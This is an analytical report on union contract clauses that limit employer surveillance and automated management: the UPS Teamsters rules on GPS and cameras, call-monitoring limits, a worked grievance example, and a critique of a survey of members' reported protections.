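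The employer would say that it has introduced nothing new. The contract permits the cameras, which are in the same places and record the same floor as before. Supervisors were always allowed to watch the footage and write down who left a workstation. Software vendors also release updates constantly, and if each one required 60 days' notice, the union would receive so many letters that it would stop reading them. An arbitrator has to apply the contract as written, and DHL's contract, for instance, expressly forbids arbitrators to add to its terms.

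If the union goes to the NLRB instead, some precedent helps the employer, because the duty to bargain applies only to changes that are material, substantial and significant. In *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976), a company replaced handwritten time records with a time clock. The Board held that the company did not have to bargain because the clock was just a more dependable way to enforce an existing rule. In 2015, lawyers in the general counsel's office took a similar view of a beer distributor that put a GPS tracker on a driver's truck when it already had a private investigator following him.

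The union would reply that the change is obvious to anyone who works there. Forty cameras produce 320 hours of video in an eight-hour shift, which no supervisor would watch, so workers could assume that nobody would look unless something went wrong. Now software examines every minute and creates a record of each worker, including time away from a workstation, which nobody at the warehouse had recorded before. The time clock in *Rust Craft*, by contrast, recorded hours that employees were already writing down. The software can also make mistakes that a camera cannot, such as counting a trip to fetch a pallet jack as idle time. Measuring idle time also has little to do with safety or security, the only purposes for which the contract permits cameras.

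On these facts the union has the better argument. The employer's strongest point, that supervisors could have done the same thing themselves, is true only in theory. The answer would depend on what the software does. A program that detects smoke on the same video gives the employer no information about individual workers, so it would be hard to call it new monitoring. Software that flags dangerous lifting is a closer case, because it serves the safety purpose in the contract but still produces a record that a supervisor could use against a worker.

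The union could still lose at the NLRB if it waived its right to bargain. Under *Endurance*, a union that permits cameras for safety and security has not specifically agreed to let the employer measure idle time. Under *MV Transportation*, a management-rights clause that lets the employer "monitor performance" might be enough to allow it. The union can also lose its right to bargain if it learns of a planned change and does not ask to negotiate. It must file any charge with the NLRB within six months of clearly knowing that the employer has acted.

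The outcome would vary among real contracts. At Marriott, if the hotel had the cameras before the agreement, the software would at least change or expand an existing technology, so the union would be entitled to 30 days' notice. The dispute would be over whether the software counts as new technology, which requires 165 days' notice. At UPS, the company could argue that software is neither equipment nor materials, and the union would have to persuade an arbitrator that a camera with new abilities is changed equipment. DHL would probably have to notify the union, since Article 27 covers technological changes in general, but it could do so the day before the change. The New York hotel clause is the clearest of the four, at least as the union summarizes it, because it mentions AI as well as new technology.

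A contract could avoid much of this argument by requiring notice of any new use of worker data, whether or not the employer buys new equipment.

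## Limits on data collection and rights to challenge decisions

A union that gets good notice of a new tool still has to settle what the tool may record and what workers can do about a bad result. The other four provisions in the 2025 survey limit what data the employer collects, give workers access to it, let them correct it, and let them dispute decisions made with it.

Suppose the call-center agent got her low tone score because the software misclassified her accent as irritation. A limit on data collection could have stopped the employer from scoring tone. A right of access would let her hear the recording and see the score, but not change either. A right to correction would remove the score from her record and her average, though the reprimand might stand. A successful dispute would cancel the reprimand but could leave the false score on her record, where it would count toward the next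 reprimand.

A limit on data collection protects workers even if they never complain, while the other provisions require someone to ask for the data, report an error or contest a decision. However, a limit does not address errors in the data that the employer may still collect.

The right to dispute decisions overlaps most with protections unions already have, since just cause and the grievance procedure cover most discipline. It adds more when software makes decisions other than discipline. An agent who loses her weekend shifts because of a low score has not been disciplined, so she may have no grievance unless her contract also covers scheduling.

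Few contracts set out all four rights as clearly as the survey does. The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) gives UPS drivers good access to one kind of data, their working time. Under Article 12, they can inspect the hours their handheld computers recorded and get a printout. UPS may not alter the records to reduce a driver's paid time without the driver's knowledge. It also had to introduce a payroll system by January 2026 that shows the time, date and nature of any change a manager makes. Drivers can therefore find errors easily, but Article 12 has no separate procedure for correcting them. If a manager refuses to fix an error, the driver would have to file a grievance.

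### Call monitoring and other limits on use

Telephone companies monitored their workers' calls long before AI could score those calls. The Center for American Progress reports that the Communications Workers of America (CWA) has negotiated limits on this monitoring at AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other companies over the past 30 years. These contracts cap the number of calls a company can monitor, bar the use of recorded calls in discipline, and restrict monitoring to feedback and training.

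A cap on monitored calls mattered less when a supervisor had to listen to each one. Software can score every call, so the same cap could now prevent far more monitoring, if scoring a call counts as monitoring it. A union with an old clause would benefit from settling that question before the company buys the software.

The effect of the limits also depends on how managers apply them. Kresge describes a 2012 CWA contract with the telephone company Qwest that requires training for managers and uniform guidelines, and lets employees see the data. Without uniform guidelines, a supervisor could stay within the cap and still use most of it on one disliked employee. PhoneArena's *AT&T agrees to raise wages, give parental leave* reports that a CWA agreement for 13,000 AT&T employees restricts cameras in call centers.

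Other unions have limited when employers can collect data or how they can use it. Kresge found a contract that lets Massachusetts state engineers and scientists turn off GPS at lunch, on breaks and outside working hours. Major League Baseball's 2017 contract lets players refuse wearable devices without penalty and bars clubs from using data from performance technology to set salaries. The basketball and football contracts also keep sensor data out of players' contract negotiations.

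Athletes have unusual bargaining power, but the problem their unions addressed is common. A player might welcome a sensor that warns of a strained muscle but fear that the club will use the same reading to offer less money. By restricting how the club uses the data, the union lets players have the medical benefit without that risk.

### Bans on particular tools

*Protecting Worker Privacy*, a guide from the Machinists' union (IAM), recommends that negotiators first seek a complete ban on workplace surveillance. If they can't get one, it advises them to fight for a right to know about the monitoring and a clause defining its purpose and scope.

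One of the clearest bans is in Accenture Flex and Alphabet Workers Union-CWA's *Collective Bargaining Agreement*, which took effect in January 2025 and forbids the employer from using keystroke or mouse monitoring programs "to track or assess an Employee". It covers workers who write and design help pages for Google, and who numbered only about 25 according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024). According to the Alphabet Workers Union, 118 workers voted to unionize in June 2023, and Google soon laid off all but 40.

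The ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a particular use of keystroke data is fair. But it covers only keystroke and mouse programs, so Accenture could still take screenshots or record which applications are open. The contract also sets up a committee of two employees and two managers to discuss the workers' tools every quarter, but management only has to make a good-faith effort to respond to feedback.

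The ban also binds only Accenture Flex, which the contract defines as the employer. If Google ran monitoring software on its own systems, the union would have a harder time challenging it. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of these workers and ordered it to bargain (Smith 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*). If the ruling stands on appeal, the union can seek the same ban from Google.

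A 2022 contract at the data-center company Evoque, which CWA (2023) published, goes much further. In one sentence of an attached letter, the company agrees not to monitor employees electronically or use electronic monitoring as a basis for discipline. The letter does not define monitoring. Data centers need security cameras and door-access records, so an arbitrator might hesitate to treat every camera as a violation. The promise about discipline would be easier to apply, because the union would only have to show that the company used such records to discipline someone.

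Construction unions are also concerned about software on workers' own phones. A fire-sprinkler contract bars company apps on members' personal devices if the apps can track location or record a time stamp, according to NLRB Research's *Workplace Surveillance* (2026). A language model wrote the memo, and NLRB Research warns that it may contain errors. Its quotation from the Accenture contract is accurate, which is some reason to trust its other quotations.

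### When management keeps control

Other contracts protect the employer's right to monitor. The same memo quotes a contract between a security officers' union and Costa Security Services that lets the company decide "the methods and means of monitoring, evaluating or investigating" employees, including video and electronic monitoring. The union can file a grievance arguing that the company's rules are unreasonable. But because the clause explicitly mentions monitoring, the union would probably have given up its right to bargain over new cameras even under the stricter legal test for waiver.

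AFSCME, a large union of public employees, includes a milder sample clause in its training slides, *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*. Under this clause, cameras are "primarily" for security, but managers may review footage to investigate misconduct and decide on discipline. This hardly limits the employer, though an employee facing discipline over the footage may ask to review it.

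In its slides, AFSCME suggests several changes to the clause. The first extends it from cameras to all electronic monitoring, including GPS, software and AI. Another would require the employer to verify any automated inference independently and forbid discipline based on the inference alone. Independent verification would require a manager to check whether a score was right, while a contract that required only human review would let the manager approve a reprimand after a glance at the score.

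The slides also propose that employers keep monitoring data only as long as its stated purpose requires, and never sell it or share it with third parties. A shorter retention period makes it harder for a manager to search old location records for a reason to fire someone. But deleting data sooner can also destroy evidence that would clear a worker, so a good retention clause would require the employer to preserve any data relevant to an open grievance.

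Deleting the data does not cancel discipline that has already resulted from it, but a separate provision in Accenture's contract resets an employee's disciplinary status after nine months without related trouble. After that, the employer generally cannot count the old warning toward a harsher penalty.

Joint committees with expertise and some power can keep up with technology better than a fixed list of banned tools can. Professional basketball's 2017 contract created a committee on wearable devices and let the players' union hire experts to validate the devices and set security standards for them. Without an expert, a call-center committee might never learn whether a tone-scoring program gives lower scores to agents with accents.

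### The UPS clause on technology and discipline

UPS began fitting trucks with new surveillance cameras in 2022, while drivers were complaining that the trucks had no air conditioning. The cameras became an issue in the 2023 contract talks. Hadero (2023) reported in *UPS reaches deal with 340,000-person union, averting potentially disastrous strike* that the two sides reached a tentative deal in late July, before a strike began. The Center for American Progress is therefore wrong to say that the contract followed a nationwide strike. Members ratified the contract on 22 August, according to Hadero and Ott (2023), and it runs until July 2028.

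Article 6, Section 6 treats each kind of device differently. In the table below, "telematics" means data a vehicle transmits about itself and how someone is driving it.

| Device | What UPS may do with it | Role in discipline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS and telematics | Track vehicles and employees | Cannot be the only evidence, except for dishonesty |
| Outward-facing cameras | Record the road | None |
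| Driver-facing cameras and in-cab audio | Nothing; UPS must disable any recording or monitoring functions | None |
| Driver-facing sensors | Sound an alert about distracted driving; identify coaching needs during training and a driver's first 30 days | None, and cannot be the sole reason to disqualify a new driver |

The rule on sensors is stronger than the rule on GPS. If a contract only forbids discipline based "solely" on GPS, a supervisor can still use the data to decide whom to watch. A supervisor who notices three suspicious stops on a map might park nearby the next day, see the driver take a long break and use that observation as evidence. UPS cannot use driver-facing sensors for any purpose during any phase of discipline, which seems to rule out using them to start an investigation.

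Before 2023, the GPS rule protected only drivers, and only against being fired. UPS could still suspend them on GPS data alone, as Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* complained. In the new contract, the negotiators replaced "driver" with "employee" and "discharged" with "disciplined". They kept a separate requirement that UPS confirm violations "warranting discharge" by direct observation or other corroborating evidence. The Center for American Progress says this requirement also covers lesser discipline, but the contract's text does not support that.

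The exception for dishonesty is the clause's main weakness. The contract defines dishonesty as an intentional act or omission by which an employee intends to defraud the company, and a driver's failure to remember exactly what the technology recorded does not by itself qualify. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union, has argued that the definition offers little protection. In *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"*, written about an earlier contract with similar language, the group reported that UPS had fired drivers for dishonesty and falsifying records, including over recorded delivery attempts. The group opposed the union leaders who negotiated that contract and had reason to stress its flaws, but its reading of the exception is correct, because UPS does not need a second source of evidence if it proves intent to defraud.

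Drivers have also disputed what counts as a camera. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to the union's leadership, published a complaint that a device in UPS trucks violates the camera ban because it analyzes data from an inward-facing sensor to warn drivers about distraction. The contract expressly allows driver-facing sensors to trigger such alerts. But it also prohibits inward-facing cameras altogether and then requires UPS to disable the functions of "driver-facing cameras", which seems to imply that some trucks have them. If the device has a lens but records nothing, either side could find support in the text. The union can at least ask UPS for evidence that it has disabled the recording functions.

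### Why employers monitor

Employers have good reasons to collect some of this data. Alerting a distracted driver, for example, may prevent a death. Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth gives other examples, such as GPS panic buttons for hotel housekeepers and cameras that detect danger around heavy machinery. In the report's survey, 42 percent of workers agreed that their organization used the technology to protect health and safety, compared with 31 percent who thought it was for discipline.

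The UPS clause on sensors is meant to keep their safety benefit while removing the threat of punishment. A driver who looks at a phone hears a warning immediately, and no supervisor needs to see a recording. An employer might raise the serious objection that it needs to know about a driver who triggers the alarm 20 times a day. If that driver later hits a pedestrian, the victim's lawyer will ask why the company did nothing. The UPS contract addresses this objection only for drivers in training or in their first 30 days, whom the company can coach using sensor data. Other contracts allow employers to use monitoring data after an accident or when there is imminent danger.

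Theft is harder to accommodate, because a warning will not stop a thief. Delivery drivers work alone, so GPS may be the only evidence that one took a package home. A strict rule against relying on GPS could make some thefts impossible to prove. The Teamsters accepted an exception for intentional fraud, and Kresge found contracts elsewhere that allow monitoring data in discipline only for crimes or a few other serious matters. These exceptions are reasonable if they stay narrow, but a manager could describe an ordinary mistake as fraud to avoid having to find a witness.

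Employers more often monitor calls to improve customer service. An employer can learn from a recording that agents are giving customers the wrong refund policy, then retrain them. The telephone contracts allow this but bar employers from using the recordings to discipline agents. This rule may even give employers better information, since agents who don't fear punishment have less reason to avoid difficult calls or follow a useless script.

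Some employers also argue that monitoring makes evaluations more accurate. The 2026 report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth traces this argument to at least 1986, when computer scientists described it as part of a controversy over "computerized performance monitoring". Software can count every completed task, while a supervisor may favor friends or remember only an employee's worst day. But the count is fair only if it captures the work that matters. A customer service agent who spends 40 minutes helping a confused customer may look less productive than one who hangs up after five.

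Workers can benefit from accurate records too. GPS data could clear a driver accused by a customer of never arriving. A rule that bars employers from relying solely on such data would still let the driver use it as a defense. Access and correction clauses would help both sides, because an employer that wants accurate evaluations should want to know about its errors.

### A grievance over a seat belt

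Suppose telematics data indicate that a UPS driver drove for two minutes without a seat belt. The next morning, her supervisor suspends her for three days. She has eight years on the job and no earlier seat-belt violations. She insists that she was wearing her seat belt and files a grievance.

How UPS can use the report depends first on the type of device it came from. This report came from telematics, which the contract allows UPS to consider along with other evidence. If it had come from a driver-facing sensor for distracted driving, UPS could not have used it in discipline at all.

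The driver then needs the underlying data. Article 6 does not give her a right to see it, and Article 12 covers working time and certain electronic messages, so the union would probably have to rely on its legal right to request relevant information. Suppose the log shows the belt fastening and unfastening 11 times in two minutes, which no driver would do, and a garage record shows that a mechanic replaced the buckle switch a week later. The union would need these records to discover that a faulty switch probably caused the alert.

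A correction clause would let her remove the false alert. This would help even if UPS withdrew the suspension, because the contract treats a second identical infraction more seriously than the first. If the alert stayed on her record, a supervisor might count it as the first violation the next time the switch failed.

The suspension seems to violate the contract even without the garage record, because UPS has only telematics data and nobody has accused her of dishonesty. The supervisor might have better evidence if another manager had seen her leave without her seat belt on, or if she had admitted it. Her first conversation with the supervisor is therefore important, since a nervous answer like "I suppose I could have forgotten" may give UPS the evidence it was missing. Federal law generally lets a private-sector union member ask for a representative at an interview that she reasonably believes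 could lead to discipline, and she would be wise to ask for one.

UPS would have a stronger argument if it had already counseled her about her seat belt and then issued only a written warning. One sentence of the clause forbids all discipline based solely on tracking data. Another forbids a warning based solely on that data unless the driver has first had verbal counseling for the same infraction, which implies that UPS may issue such a warning after counseling. The conflict appears to result from the 2023 changes, since the two sentences were consistent when the first covered only firing.

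UPS could argue that the specific sentence about warnings should override the general one. The union would answer that the negotiators deliberately expanded the protection to cover all discipline, not just firing, and that the clause refers to a warning as discipline. The union's reading explains the change better, but UPS could reasonably ask why the sentence about warnings is still there if such warnings are never allowed.

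If local representatives cannot settle the grievance, a dispute over this national contract language can go to a committee with equal numbers of union and UPS representatives. A majority decision is binding. If the committee deadlocks and refers the case to arbitration, the arbitrator has up to six months from receiving it to offer a hearing date. The driver could recover three days' pay but may wait most of a year for it.

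The same alert would have different consequences under other contracts. The table shows how their wording would apply to her case if each contract covered delivery drivers and telematics.

| Wording | What would happen to the driver |
| --- | --- |
| Evoque's ban on using monitoring for discipline | The company could not use the alert against her |
| AFSCME's proposed rule on human review | The company would have to verify the alert independently and could not rely on it alone |
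| AFSCME's sample clause on security footage | The company could use the alert, and she could ask to see the data |
| Accenture's rules on discipline | The company would need just cause and would normally start with a written warning |
| Costa's management-rights clause | The company could use the alert, and the union could challenge the reasonableness of its rule |

She would be at much greater risk under the UPS contract if the company accused her of dishonesty instead. Suppose she recorded a delivery attempt at 2:10 p.m., but GPS placed her truck half a mile away, and UPS fired her. If UPS can prove that she intended to defraud the company, the GPS record may be enough to justify the firing. She might reply that she had walked to a locked apartment building or tapped the wrong address on her handheld computer. The arbitrator would have to decide whether she lied, since the GPS record shows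 only where the truck was.

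## Whether members' reports match their contracts

In the survey, 38 percent of union members said their contract had an AMS provision. This is reported coverage. Nobody has measured written coverage, the share of members whose contract text contains such a provision. The two can differ because members don't know what is in their contract, remember protections it doesn't contain, find no survey option that fits their clause, or answer carelessly.

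Of these errors, ignorance of the contract lowers reported coverage, false recall raises it, and ill-fitting answer options can do either. Careless answering probably raises it too, because mistakenly ticking any one of six boxes makes a member appear covered.

### What workers know about written terms

Union contracts can be "dense, legalistic, and shaped by unwritten past practices", according to Labor Notes' *Help Members Know Their Contract*, and sometimes they aren't in most employees' first language. Many members also play little part in negotiating them. Of the members who remembered the last round of bargaining, 57 percent told Hertel-Fernandez that their union had formed a bargaining committee with members, and 41 percent said it had invited members to the sessions. Because some members answered "don't know", the share with written coverage could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent,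 even if every other answer was correct.

The best evidence on how well workers know such terms comes from pensions. Mitchell (1987), in *Worker Knowledge of Pension Provisions*, compared the answers of 637 private-sector workers with the official documents of their 551 pension plans. Of those who answered, 87 percent correctly named the type of plan they had, but workers did much worse on the detailed rules. When asked what age or length of service they needed to retire early, 39 percent had no answer, and only about a third of the rest were right. The GAO estimated from 1983 data that over 40 percent of workers in plans with early retirement were wrong or unsure about whether they were eligible.

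AMS provisions are more like the early-retirement rules than the type of plan, because a member may go years without needing them. Many of the pension errors understated what workers had. In plans where the employer pays into an individual account, 91 percent of the plan documents provided for employer contributions, but only 42 percent of the workers believed their employer contributed. If union members make the same kind of mistake, more of them have AMS provisions in their contracts than report having them. Mitchell found that union members knew more about their pensions than other workers did. But the law required employers to give workers documents describing the plan, and members may well know less about a surveillance clause than about their retirement.

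Members may report protections that their contracts don't contain. They may remember a demand that the union dropped during bargaining, or think that a company policy is part of the contract. Union summaries can also mislead members. The Teamsters (2023) told members in a summary of the 2023 UPS contract that the new language prevents "any discipline based solely on technology", without mentioning the exception for dishonesty. A driver who read only the summary would be right that the contract has such a clause but would overestimate its protection.

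The survey contains a hint of false recall. Of the 985 members who could say when their union last negotiated the contract, 34.7 percent reported a provision. Since the figure for all 1,634 members was 38 percent, about 43 percent of the other 649 must have reported one. These 649 either did not know when the union had last negotiated or said they had no contract in place, so one would expect them to know less about AMS provisions and to report fewer. Chance would rarely produce an 8-point gap in samples this large. Some of the 649 may be recent hires who work under good contracts that predate them, but others were probably guessing.

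### When beliefs are enough

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that members' knowledge of their contracts may be inaccurate or incomplete, but defends the survey by arguing that what members believe about a contract shapes how they behave at work.

This defense is a good answer to ignorance and false recall. Even a false belief can matter, since a call-center agent who wrongly thinks she can correct her tone score may ask to, and her supervisor may agree. The defense therefore supports his findings about awareness, including his advice that unions make sure members know about their provisions.

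It does not help with the other two errors. Someone who ticks boxes without reading them is not reporting a belief. A member whose clause is missing from the list may understand the contract, but the survey cannot record that clause.

Members' beliefs about their contracts also can't establish what unions have won. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report, Hertel-Fernandez urges union leaders to learn from unions in sectors that are "more actively negotiating" over these technologies, but he identified those sectors from members' answers. A union that publicizes mediocre clauses well could appear to have stronger protections than a union whose members haven't read its excellent ones.

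### A UPS driver and the six options

The best-known tracking rule in the Teamsters contract with UPS bars the company from disciplining employees based solely on GPS or telematics, except for dishonesty. This rule limits how UPS uses the data, but none of the six survey options describes a limit on use. A UPS driver who has read the whole contract would still have to work out whether another provision fits one of the options.

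| Survey option | Closest UPS language | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to workers | UPS must notify the union of technological changes | Doubtful, because the notice goes to the union |
| Explanation of data use | UPS must give the union details of the change | Doubtful, because the clause does not mention data |
| Limits on collection | No inward-facing cameras or in-cab audio recording | Yes |
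| Access to data | Drivers can inspect their recorded working time | Arguably, if time records count as tracking data |
| Correction of data | No separate procedure | No |
| Dispute of decisions | Drivers can file a grievance over discipline | Arguably, though the right is not specific to data |

A reader would tick between one and five boxes, depending on how strictly they read this contract. Any of those answers would count toward the 38 percent, so the headline measure works for this contract, but the figures for individual provisions depend on the reader.

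It works only because the negotiators added the ban on cameras and audio in 2023. Under the previous contract, which already had a weaker version of the GPS rule, a strict reader might have ticked "none of the above". A call-center agent might also tick it if their contract lets the company record every call but never use the recordings in discipline. That protection is stronger than a letter announcing new software, which has its own box on the list. The lack of an option for limits like these probably lowered reported coverage.

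The option on disputing decisions could have raised the share of members reporting protections. Almost any union member can file a grievance over a suspension, including one that began with tracking data, so a member could truthfully tick this box under a contract that never mentions monitoring. Fewer than one in five members ticked it, which suggests that most read the option more narrowly. A seventh option, on whether the contract limits the use of tracking data in discipline, would have covered the driver's rule directly.

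### Careless answers

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* shows how much people who click through surveys for the reward can distort the results. In a 2022 test, 12 percent of respondents under 30 and 24 percent of those who identified as Hispanic claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a license rounds to zero. Pew suspects that some respondents falsely claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions, and it does not conclude that people in these groups are worse at answering surveys.

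YouGov's panel has apparently had this problem too. In December 2023, a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3 percent. Good Authority, a political science site, attributes the difference to YouGov's use of an opt-in panel. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the YouGov result "almost certainly wrong".

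Around the time of the union survey, YouGov said it removed people who answered too fast or kept choosing the same response. Pew Research Center warns that these standard checks miss most bogus respondents. Shakespeare (2026), who co-founded YouGov and runs it, later described additional checks in *Reality Report*: attention checks, tests for implausible claims and a quality score built from more than 600 indicators. Shakespeare adds that everyone YouGov invites gets some survey to take, so they have no need to lie to qualify.

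In November 2025, YouGov compared its panel with those of other suppliers and found a fraud rate of 0.6 percent, against an average of 16.6 percent. YouGov ran the test itself, ten months after the union interviews, and measured fraud rather than inattention. Still, at that rate only about ten of the 1,634 union respondents would be fraudulent.

The most suspicious answers in the union survey are from members who ticked all six provisions. About 50 people, or 3.1 percent of members, did so, while 1.3 percent ticked five. The pattern could come from careless answers, thorough contracts, or members who sincerely assume that their union has covered everything.

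Dropping everyone who ticked all six provisions would lower the headline figure only from 38 to 36 percent. The share reporting the rarest provision, the right to correct data, would fall more, from 12 to 9 percent, because about a quarter of the members who reported it had ticked all six.

Careless answers could also have put nonmembers in the union sample. Suppose a survey of 1,000 workers includes 100 union members, and 3 percent of the other 900 say yes to a question about membership without reading it. The union sample would then have 127 people, and more than a fifth of them, 27, would not be members. YouGov says it takes eligibility from stored profiles where possible, which would reduce this risk, but it is unclear whether it did so here.

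None of this shows that careless answers inflated the results, but Hertel-Fernandez could test for it with the data he already has. The survey included another list of boxes, on how the union had prepared for bargaining, and he could see whether the same people ticked every box there. He could also check how long they took to answer. In a future survey, he could include unlikely claims, such as having visited the International Space Station, to identify people who say yes carelessly. Pew Research Center did this in a 2024 test on another company's sample. When it removed respondents who had said yes to such a claim, the share answering yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions fell from 7 percent to 1 percent.

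### Why older contracts had more reported provisions

Members reported the most AMS provisions in the oldest contracts. Hertel-Fernandez had expected more in newer contracts, because the technology has spread and unions have paid it more attention. The table, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's appendix, groups members by the year their union last negotiated.

| | 2021 or earlier | 2022 | 2023 | 2024–25 |
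| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Any provision** | **51.5%** | **22.7%** | **30.8%** | **36.0%** |
| Notice | 30.1% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| Explanation | 25.1% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| Limits on collection | 17.3% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| Access | 17.3% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| Correction | 16.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% |
| Dispute | 21.2% | 10.9% | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| Respondents | 158 | 173 | 253 | 401 |

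Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the groups are small. The standard error of a percentage, a measure of how much it would typically vary between random samples, is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of respondents. That gives 4.0 points for the oldest contracts and 3.2 points for those from 2022. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of 4.0² + 3.2², or 5.1 points. Weighting the answers raises this by about a sixth, to 5.9 points, judging by the standard error that Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues gave for another question. The gap is 28.8 points, almost five times as large. Even compared with all the newer contracts combined, which average about 32 percent, the oldest group is ahead by about four standard errors.

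One possible explanation is that members need time to learn their contract. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that this fully explains the pattern, because the differences between contract years vary by provision. They are small for limits on data collection, for example, and large for notice. This is a weak reason for doubt, because the four groups fall in the same order for all six provisions (oldest contracts first, then 2024–25, 2023 and 2022), so a single cause could be affecting all six by different amounts. A better reason is that members with contracts from 2022 reported fewer provisions than members with contracts from 2024, even though they had had more time to learn their contracts.

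Unions seldom write a contract from scratch, and clauses usually survive from one contract to the next. In the draft that the Teamsters marked up for the 2023 UPS contract, many sections are marked "[No change]". So even if unions won more clauses before 2022, that alone wouldn't explain why newer contracts would have fewer of them. Either unions would have had to give up provisions they already had, or the older contracts would have to belong to different kinds of workplaces.

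Members under older contracts quite plausibly work in different kinds of workplaces from members under newer ones. By early 2025, unions had replaced many of the contracts they signed before 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Shorter CBA Lifespans Could Be a Boon for Unions* (2020) examined 425 contracts ratified in the first half of 2020 and found that 15 percent would last a year or less, an unusually high share. The contracts from 2021 or earlier that still covered members were therefore mostly long ones or expired ones that nobody had replaced. Teachers' contracts, for instance, generally stay in effect until there is a new agreement. NCTQ, a research group on teacher policy, found one in Buffalo that had been in effect for 16 years.

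This might not raise the figure. Members in education reported relatively few provisions, so a large number of old teachers' contracts would lower it. Hertel-Fernandez adjusted some of his other comparisons for union and sector, but he presents the results by contract date unadjusted.

Careless answers could also contribute. The survey let members enter a year, and the oldest group covers every year before 2022, so a member who typed an arbitrary year would probably fall into that group. Carelessness could explain the whole gap with the newer contracts only if about 46 of the group's 158 members answered carelessly and all of them reported a provision. They could not have ticked every box, because limits on data collection are only 3 percentage points more common in the oldest contracts than in the newer ones combined.

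Members could have clicked options near the top of the list, as inattentive people often do. The largest differences, 11 points for notice and 10 for explanation, are on the first two options in the list as Hertel-Fernandez prints it. But old contracts with general clauses on notice of new technology would produce much the same pattern.

Unreliable answers and differences between workplaces seem more likely explanations than a real decline in what unions win. The rise from 22.7 percent in 2022 contracts to 36.0 percent in the newest is easier to believe because it fits unions' growing interest in the subject. It could also mean that members remember a contract better just after voting on it.

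### How AFSCME misread the dates

In slides for a July 2026 training on electronic monitoring, AFSCME said that "about a third" of union members had reported at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and that half "were in place before 2022". AFSCME named no source on the slide, but the figures closely match the 34.7 and 51.5 percent in Hertel-Fernandez's appendix.

If AFSCME's percentages came from there, it reversed the second one. Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51.5 percent reported a provision, but AFSCME's claim would require that half of the members who reported a provision had contracts that old. The oldest group has 158 members, so about 81 of them reported a provision. That is about 24 percent of the roughly 343 members who reported one across all four groups.

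The survey asked when the union had last negotiated the contract, which may be years after it won a particular clause, so even the 24 percent does not date the provisions themselves. A UPS driver who answered "2023" would be counted with the 2023 contracts, although the rule on GPS and discipline is older. Dating such clauses from when they were first won would raise the share in place before 2022 above 24 percent, possibly to half, but the survey can't show by how much.

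### Matching answers to contracts

Researchers could check the reports' accuracy against the contracts. They would ask respondents for their employer, job and union local, then find the contract in force at the time of each interview, including any local supplements and attached letters. Two people who had not seen the respondent's answers would read the contract and record which of the six provisions it contained.

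Mitchell had this kind of data because the surveyors asked workers to name who provided their pension and then obtained the plan documents. Union contracts may be harder to collect, particularly from private employers, though unions keep their own files and AFSCME has a contracts database. According to Shakespeare, YouGov can contact panelists again, so it might be possible to reach some of the original 1,634, but they would have to agree to name their employer.

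Hertel-Fernandez suggests comparing members' perceptions with reports from union leaders and employers. That would be cheaper than reading the contracts, but leaders and managers can misremember a contract too. The contract text is a better standard, as long as the people reading it agree in advance how to treat hard cases, such as whether an ordinary grievance procedure counts as a right to dispute decisions made with data.

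Matching a few hundred members to their contracts might be enough for a useful national estimate, provided they included people who had answered "don't know" or "none of the above". Suppose 80 percent of the members who reported a provision really had one, and 30 percent of all the others did too. Written coverage would then be 0.38 × 80 plus 0.62 × 30, or about 49 percent. That is well above the 38 percent who reported a provision, even though one in five of those members was wrong.

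## Which union members report protection and which workers lack it

More than half of the members of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) reported an AMS provision, compared with about one in six members of AFSCME. The table gives figures for nine unions, taken from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Additional survey results in tables*.

| Union | Main groups of workers | At least one provision | Respondents |
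| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEIU | Health care, building services, government | 54.5% | 194 |
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | Vehicle manufacturing, universities | 46.3% | 43 |
| Teamsters | Trucking, delivery, warehouses | 39.2% | 72 |
| CWA | Telecoms, media | 34.8% | 56 |
| AFGE | Federal government | 24.1% | 47 |
| United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) | Grocery stores, meatpacking | 21.8% | 56 |
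| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | Schools, colleges, some hospitals | 20.6% | 98 |
| National Education Association (NEA) | Schools | 17.9% | 157 |
| AFSCME | State and local government | 17.4% | 125 |

Most of these groups are small. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' election report, which used the same interviews, gave standard errors of about 4 points for SEIU and 8 for CWA. Doubling these gives a rough margin of error, so the true figure could plausibly be from 46 to 63 percent at SEIU and from about 20 to 50 percent at CWA. The election report also required at least 50 respondents per union. The UAW and AFGE had fewer, and the UAW's 46.3 percent represents only about 20 people.

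The gap between SEIU and AFSCME is more than six standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But the order of the UAW, the Teamsters and CWA could easily change in another sample.

SEIU may communicate better with its members, who would then know more about their contracts. The election report allows a partial test, because members said how often their local told them about state and local government. Fifteen percent of SEIU members said they never received such updates, compared with 49 percent of UFCW members, which fits the explanation. But the figure was only 13 percent at both teachers' unions, whose members reported few provisions. The test is weak because political updates are not contract education, but it gives no reason to think that communication explains the ranking.

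CWA's result is low for a union known for limiting call monitoring, perhaps partly because the survey had no answer option for limits on how employers use data.

### Public and private employees

AFGE, AFT, NEA and AFSCME represent mainly government workers, and only about 19 percent of their 427 respondents reported a contract provision. Yet Hertel-Fernandez found no difference in reported coverage between the public and private sectors. In its summary, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports no "large" difference.

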